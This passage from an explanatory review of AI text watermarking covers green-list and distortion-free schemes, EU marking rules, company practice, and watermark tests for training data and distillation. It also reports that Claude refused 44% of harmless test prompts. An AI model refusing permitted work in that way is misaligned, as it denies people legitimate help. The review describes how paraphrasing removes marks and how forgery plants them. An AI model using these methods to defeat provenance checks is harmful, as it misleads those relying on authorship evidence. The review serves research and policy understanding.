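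Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, report that every text in which their detector had found the green-list watermark lost it after paraphrasing. But they tested only 30 marked texts, and the detector had missed 21 of them before paraphrasing. The 100 successful removals all come from rewrites of the other nine. Removing a mark that weak shows little about how well a stronger one would survive. Their summary of WaterPark, a 2025 comparison of ten watermarks, is more informative. A single paraphrase by ChatGPT brought detection below 30% for every method. Results also varied widely between models. After the same attack, the detector caught 86% of the green-list texts from the old OPT model but only 33% of those from a Llama 3 model.

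The 2023 results therefore do not carry over to a current chatbot and a current paraphraser. The length argument can still be right, since a smaller excess of green tokens only means that detection needs more text. But it may need far more than a user is likely to submit.

### Whether better paraphrasers must win

Tests show only what existing paraphrasers can do. Sadasivan and colleagues tried to settle the matter in general with a limit on every possible detector. Let V be the total variation distance between human and machine text, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any one set of texts. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. A detector picks out a set of texts to flag, so its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most V. Applying this at every threshold gives

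AUC ≤ 1/2 + V − V²/2.

V is the total variation distance between the distributions of machine and human text. If V is 0.1, the best possible AUC is 0.595, little better than guessing. A detector can catch 90% of machine text while wrongly flagging 1% of human text only if V is at least 0.89.

The proof is short and correct, so the dispute is over how to apply it. The first premise is that V shrinks as models improve. The evidence for this came from small networks trained on artificial sequences, and from GPT-2 models whose text the researchers compared with web text after sorting tokens into only five groups. Kirchenbauer and colleagues doubt that the premise will hold for commercial models, because companies want clear, polished prose and have little reason to imitate a random member of the public.

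Applying the theorem to watermarks requires a further premise. A watermark moves machine text away from human text, and Sadasivan and colleagues accept that V, the distance between the two, can then be close to 1, which allows a nearly perfect detector under the bound. They therefore apply the theorem to rewrites of a given passage, comparing a paraphrasing model's with people's. If the two are very similar, a detector that catches the model's rewrites must also flag people's rewrites.

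The strength of this argument depends on which people the paraphraser is compared with. The Maryland students rewrote watermarked text, and the detector correctly flagged most of their rewrites, because the text did come from a model. Flagging would be a mistake only for people who expressed the same content without ever seeing the watermarked version. A paraphraser that starts from the watermarked text would have to leave no more trace of it than those people do, which means bringing the excess of green tokens close to zero.

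Kirchenbauer and colleagues also object that detectors are not limited by how close machine text is to human text. They think the two were probably very different all along, but nobody had a simple description of the difference until the green list supplied one. Sadasivan and colleagues reply that a detector with realistic computing power cannot exploit a model's pseudo-random choices without the seed. This is a good reply for post-hoc detectors, but it does not apply to the watermark detector, which has the key.

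Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound for a single sample but point out that a detector often has several. If V is above zero and the detector has n independent samples from the same source, the distance between the two sets of samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. The number of samples needed for a given AUC grows in proportion to 1/V², like 1/ε² in the length formula. In one experiment, giving a simple classifier two texts at a time raised its AUC from 0.73 to 0.97.

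Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of a social media account with many posts, where their reply works well. Sadasivan and colleagues answer that a teacher cannot ask a student for many essays, and that sentences in one document are not independent. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent samples, but detection then requires more text.

Chakraborty and colleagues' reply fails against a paraphraser that leaves no excess of green tokens. If rewritten text contains green tokens exactly as often as human text does, a thousand such texts contain no more evidence of the watermark than one. Chakraborty and colleagues make this exception themselves for indistinguishable sources. The rewritten text might still have a recognisable machine style, but a post-hoc detector would have to find it. An evader also doesn't need to remove the whole excess, because an excess of 2%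 would take 120,000 tokens to detect, about the length of a novel.

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) reach an impossibility result by another route. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can erase it without seriously damaging the text, and prove that no strong watermark exists under two main assumptions. The first is that the attacker can judge whether an answer is still good. The second is that the attacker can make random edits that often keep the answer good and can eventually lead to very different good answers. Such an attacker can end up with effectively a random good answer without knowing the key. The detector will rarely flag that answer, because it must rarely flag unmarked text.

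How realistic these assumptions are depends on the text. Language models can already judge and edit a social media post or a routine essay well enough, and Zhang and colleagues expect the assumptions to become easier to meet as models improve. An attacker who used the watermarked model for its greater knowledge would find it harder to judge medical advice or a legal argument. Some texts, such as short programs, have few good alternatives, but their low entropy also keeps them from carrying much of a watermark.

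Under the theorem, the attacker is assured only of a good answer to the same request. Sadasivan and colleagues note that the attack preserves quality but may change the content. That is enough for a student who needs any passable essay, but not for someone who must keep a particular set of claims. The result rules out a guarantee that the watermark will survive a determined attacker, but the Maryland group never offered one and had said from the start that such an attacker could break it. The theorem doesn't show how many users will go to the trouble, which matters more as good paraphrasing gets cheaper.

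### What a surviving mark can prove

Besides removing the watermark from machine text, researchers have forged it on text that the watermarked model never wrote. Sadasivan and colleagues warn that someone could forge the watermark on offensive material to make it appear that a company's model produced it. Luan and colleagues showed in 2026 that forgery was still possible against both Maryland schemes under certain conditions, without the secret key. The false positive rate does not cover forgery, because it applies only to writers who choose their words independently of the green list.

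A small edit can make a positive result misleading, even without forgery. Suppose that a 200-token answer has 110 green tokens, for a z-score of 9.8. In the simple scheme, replacing one token changes the colour of at most two, the new token and the one after it. Replacing ten tokens therefore removes at most 20 green ones, and the score is still at least 6.5. Ten tokens are enough to change the dose in a medical answer or reverse its advice. The detector would still correctly report that a marked model generated most of the words, even though someone else had changed the dose or the advice.

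The robustness to ordinary editing that the 2023 study set out to demonstrate also lets the watermark survive malicious editing, because the detector counts green tokens and doesn't measure meaning. A positive result therefore cannot prove that the model wrote the text in its present form. Retrieval has an advantage in such a dispute because, if the provider has kept the original answer, anyone with access to it can compare the two versions and see what changed.

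## Later uses in commercial models and in tests of training data

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all put text watermarks into products, but none of them has announced that it uses the green list. Their methods are distortion-free watermarks, which leave the model's probabilities unchanged when averaged over all possible keys. Kirchenbauer's recent papers use the green list to find out what text a model was trained on.

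### Marking without distortion

In the earlier example, the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and the key puts exactly one of them on the green list. With δ = 2, the first token's probability rises to 0.985 if it is on the green list and falls to 0.549 if the other token is, for an average of 0.767.

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which replaces the nudge with a tournament. In each round, the key and the preceding tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for every token. A one-round version draws two candidates using the model's own probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, or picks at random if they tie. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. If the first token has the higher score, it loses only when both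 draws produce the second, which has a probability of 0.1² = 0.01, so it wins with a probability of 0.99. If the second token has the higher score, the first wins only when both draws produce it, which has a probability of 0.9² = 0.81. The two cases are equally likely, so the first token's average probability is still 0.9. The same holds for any starting probability p, because 1 − (1 − p)² and p² average to p.

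One round also moves the choice less than the green list does, with a difference of 0.18 between the two cases rather than 0.44. More rounds, starting from more candidates, make the preference stronger. The detector recomputes the scores for the tokens in a text and averages them. The average is about one half for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

Several groups achieved distortion-free marking in other ways. Scott Aaronson's Gumbel-max scheme gives each token a pseudo-random number R between 0 and 1 and picks the token with the largest R^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. If the two tokens in the example get R values of 0.5 and 0.8, their scores are 0.46 and 0.11, so the scheme picks the first despite its lower R. Over all keys, it picks the first token 90% of the time, which matches that token's probability. Christ, Gunn and Zamir, in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language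 Models*, aimed for marked text that nobody without the key could tell from unmarked text using realistic computing power. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, use a long sequence of random numbers as the key. Their detector looks for the best alignment between the text and the sequence, which helps the mark survive edits.

The distortion-free guarantee holds on average over keys, but a provider uses only one key when it answers a question. After any given context, that key pushes the choice one way, and the pushes even out only because contexts vary. Under Gumbel-max with a single key, the same prompt always produces the same answer, and repeated phrases can make the model loop. Meta's *TextSeal* switches at random between two keys to restore some variety. SynthID-Text can leave a context unmarked when it recurs within an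 answer, and it has a stronger setting that is not distortion-free.

To test quality, Google served a watermarked model to part of its Gemini traffic and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for the ordinary model, over nearly 20 million responses. The difference was not statistically significant, and raters who compared answers side by side in a separate study also saw no difference in quality. This is good evidence that users do not notice the watermark. But a user who doesn't spot a mistake has no reason to click thumbs-down, so it is weaker evidence about errors that read smoothly, such as the invented medical terms that researchers later found in text watermarked with SynthID.

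*Watermarks Without Verification* adds a test of the open-source version on two freely available models. In prose, the watermark changed quality no more than a different random seed did. In code, it lowered correctness by up to three percentage points on one model and had no measurable effect on the other. The detector did little better than chance on code. Removing the distortion doesn't remove the entropy problem, because when the model has only one possible next token, that token carries no signal under any of these schemes.

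### The European duty and company practice

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as artificial. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) point out in *Watermarking* that the marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only as far as technical feasibility, cost, the type of content and the state of the art allow. Without those qualifications, providers could not meet the duty for ordinary text, because a determined editor can remove any known watermark.

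According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), companies that follow the voluntary code from the Commission's AI Office are presumed to comply with the law, but they may choose another approach. About 190 organisations had signed the code by the August deadline, and the law allows a transition period for systems launched before then. A May study for the European Commission (2026) judged that marking methods do not significantly lower text quality. It recommended watermarks in the text, together with metadata in structured file formats.

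The duty lets providers choose their method, so it does not require the green list. Anthropic traces its method to Aaronson's 2022 proposal rather than to the Maryland paper. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the mark as a version of SynthID-Text that changes only the source of randomness used to pick among words. The company applies the mark worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it by region.

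Anthropic acknowledges most of the limits that research on the green list had found, including that a watermark is hard to detect in short passages, in text where the model has little choice of words, and after a complete rewrite, and that it doesn't prove authorship. Anthropic adds that if Claude only corrects grammar, it may change too few words for the mark to be detected, but a translation carries the mark throughout because Claude chooses every word.

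By early December 2026, Anthropic listed text marking for its older models as well as its new ones. On six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable when a developer changes the default sampling settings. The detector is in private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and European civil society groups can apply for access. Some businesses that must check their own Claude output can also apply.

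OpenAI took a narrower approach in October 2026, when it announced a watermark called textGrain that it would switch on for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU over the following weeks. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that developers anywhere can turn it on for selected models, but it stays off by default outside the EU. A student in Chicago therefore gets unmarked text from ChatGPT without having to look for an unmarked model. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the detector. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), OpenAI calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

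Xiang Li, the first author of the textGrain paper, explained the idea in an interview with a Chinese science newspaper (Fan 2026, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*). Suppose a model is equally likely to describe the weather as "warm" or "cold". Half the keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. The average stays at 50%, and both words remain possible under every key. TextGrain limits how much the watermark can reduce entropy, which measures how much choice is left. In this example the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.88, whereas Gumbel-max with one key would reduce it to zero.

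Such restraint probably weakens the signal. At a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. Replacing 10% of the words in 400-token texts with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%. The green list did much better in the 2026 synonym test by Luan and colleagues, but that test used a different model and a different selection of texts, so the gap may not be due to the watermark alone. The 1% target also allows far more false positives than the Maryland threshold.

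Google marks text from the Gemini app and website, according to Search Engine Journal. Google signed the European code in July but warned that further rules could hurt Europe's competitiveness while the technology is still changing. The French company Mistral published its own design in *Keyrings and TextOrca* on 2 December 2026. The design uses Gumbel-max with several hidden sets of keys to keep answers varied, and Mistral reports detection rates of 91 to 95% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

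Outsiders can check very little of this. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to determine without the key whether Claude carries a watermark. The test asked the model to complete a sentence containing a 40-digit number with one of four fruits, changing only the last digit between prompts. A keyed watermark should push the choice of fruit in a consistent direction for each digit. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 showed a large shift of this kind, while two models that Anthropic had not yet marked did not. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused some digits more than others. This broke a condition fixed in advance, so the planned decision was inconclusive. In November, after Anthropic had listed the other two models as marked, one showed a similar shift without refusing any requests, and the other still showed none. The later result supports the presence of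 a watermark, but only Anthropic's detector could confirm it.

### From marked text to marked models

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), by Tom Sander and co-authors, describes the effect behind Kirchenbauer's recent work. In green-list text, certain tokens follow certain contexts more often than in ordinary writing. A model trained on enough of this text learns this pattern, and its own predictions carry a faint trace of the same key. Sander and co-authors call this trace radioactivity.

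Distortion-free watermarks can also leave such a trace in a model trained on marked text, as *TextSeal* reports for its own scheme. The bias averages out over all possible keys, but the new model trains on text marked with only one or two of them, so it can learn the bias.

The trace is usually too weak to find in text that the suspect model writes freely, so testers use what Sander and co-authors call reading mode. They feed the model a marked document and record which token it predicts at each position from the document's own preceding words. They then count how many predictions are green, scoring each repeated context only once. This gives thousands of observations from contexts where the model may have learned the preference, but the tester needs access to the model's prediction at every position, which can mean one paid request per token through a commercial interface.

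### Testing for a protected dataset

A news publisher might want to know whether a company trained a model on its archive. *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the owner watermark the text before releasing it. The owner has a language model paraphrase the documents while applying the green-list watermark with a secret key, then publishes the paraphrases. Later, the owner tests a suspect model for a trace of that key. The trainer cannot easily filter out the marked documents if they look like any others. The method has a serious drawback for a novelist, because readers get a model's paraphrase instead of the author's sentences. It also does not help with text that is already public.

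The ordinary z-test proved unreliable for this purpose. A model's predictions, the chosen documents and a particular key can interact, so that the key happens to colour green many words that the model would have predicted anyway. Kirchenbauer and colleagues replaced the formula with a comparison between keys. The owner draws M − 1 other keys at random, scores the same predictions under all M keys, and sorts the scores from highest to lowest. If the true key has rank r, then

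p = r / M.

If the model has never trained on text marked with any of these keys, the true key is just one random key among M, so its chance of ranking in the top r is r/M. In the experiments M was a million, so a true key in third place would give a p-value of 3 in a million. First place would give 1 in a million, the smallest p-value possible without extrapolating.

This makes the test exact over a random choice of key, but an owner has to commit to one key, and some keys tend to score high even on models that have never seen marked text. In the experiments, one of two keys kept scoring higher than the other on such models. An owner with a high-scoring key could get false alarms from several models built on the same base, and these would not be independent evidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest trying keys on representative models first and keeping one that doesn't have this problem.

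For the experiments, they used FictionalQA, the collection of documents about invented people and events that Kirchenbauer had helped build for studying memorisation. They divided its 1,500 documents into 2, 4, 8 or 16 groups, marked each group with its own key (γ = 0.5, δ = 4), and mixed the results with ordinary web text. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 131 million tokens, and trained matching models on the unmarked versions for comparison. The AUC for deciding whether a model had trained on a given group depended on the size of the group and on how many times the model saw it:

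| Documents per key | 1 pass | 2 passes | 4 passes | 8 passes | 16 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 375 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| about 188 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| about 94 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The top row is the least certain because each of its cells rests on only two positive and two negative trials, but the pattern is still clear. After one pass, the test is close to guessing for all but the largest groups, and after eight passes it is nearly perfect. These figures are for an owner who tests each document separately. When the researchers instead joined the documents exactly as in training, the AUC for 94 documents and one pass rose from 0.57 to 0.71, but a real owner would not know how the trainer had cut and joined the text.

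A second set of runs used about 10 billion training tokens each, which diluted the marked text much further. The marked text made up about 0.005% of the training data when it was included once and 0.077% when it was included 16 times. When it was included once, the test could not distinguish the result from chance. The test clearly detected the marked documents only in models trained from scratch on data that included them 8 or 16 times. The signal was weaker in models that started from the already trained Qwen3. A publisher whose articles appear once in a huge web crawl would therefore probably learn nothing from the test.

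Existing methods of detecting training data did as well as the watermark or better. They use a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts a text and tends to be lower for text it has trained on. In the fine-tuning experiments, simple loss-based tests had an AUC of at least 0.97 in every setting, including those where the watermark was near chance. They were also almost perfect in the 10-billion-token runs, even after one pass.

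These rival methods need the model's loss values and either similar documents known to be absent from the training data or reference models trained with and without the documents being tested. An owner may lack these, and the methods produce no p-value without the comparison documents or reference models. The watermark test needs a known tokenizer and the model's next-token predictions, but the owner can calculate its false positive rate using only extra random keys. That may justify some loss of sensitivity in a lawsuit. The older methods look better if comparable unpublished documents exist and the trainer must hand over loss values.

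### Choosing tokens that a student will absorb

A company that sells access to a model may want evidence that competitors have trained a cheaper "student" model on its answers, a practice known as distillation. The green list can leave a trace in the student, but this often takes a watermark strong enough to make the original model's answers worse. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026), which Kirchenbauer co-wrote, describes a method meant to leave a stronger trace for the same loss in answer quality.

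Their method runs a second, "proxy" model alongside the one that answers. The proxy stands in for the unknown student. At each step, the program looks for tokens that would most increase the proxy's own preference for green tokens if it trained on them. Calculating this exactly for a whole vocabulary would be slow, so the researchers derive an approximation. If the proxy gives token t a probability qₜ, and L is the total probability it gives to green tokens, the program adds to the token's logit an amount proportional to

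qₜ(1 − L) if t is green, and −qₜL if t is red.

If the proxy gives two green tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 and a red one 0.3, then L = 0.7 and the adjustments are 0.18, 0.03 and −0.21. This rule raises the likely green token six times as much as the unlikely one, whereas the green list would raise both equally. When the proxy gives a single token nearly all the probability, all the adjustments shrink towards zero, so the rule has little effect on forced words. The formula assumes that training affects all directions in the space of logits about equally, which is exactly true only if training changes only the model's final layer.

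To test a suspect, the company gives it n different contexts and measures the average probability g that its next token is green. If g exceeds γ, a cautious upper limit on the p-value is

p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²).

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the new method gave a p-value of 0.01, compared with 0.09 for the green list, and the answering model was equally accurate with either. The new method also gave a better trade-off in dialogue and programming, even when the student and proxy had different architectures.

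A p-value of 0.01 would be weak evidence for accusing a competitor, especially if a company tested dozens of them. But the company can choose more contexts, while a teacher has only one essay. If the excess of green tokens stays the same, doubling the number of contexts squares the p-value, from 0.01 to 0.0001. By the same formula, reaching the 3 in 100,000 that the Maryland group used for text would take about 2.3 times as many contexts with the new method and 4.3 times as many with the green list.
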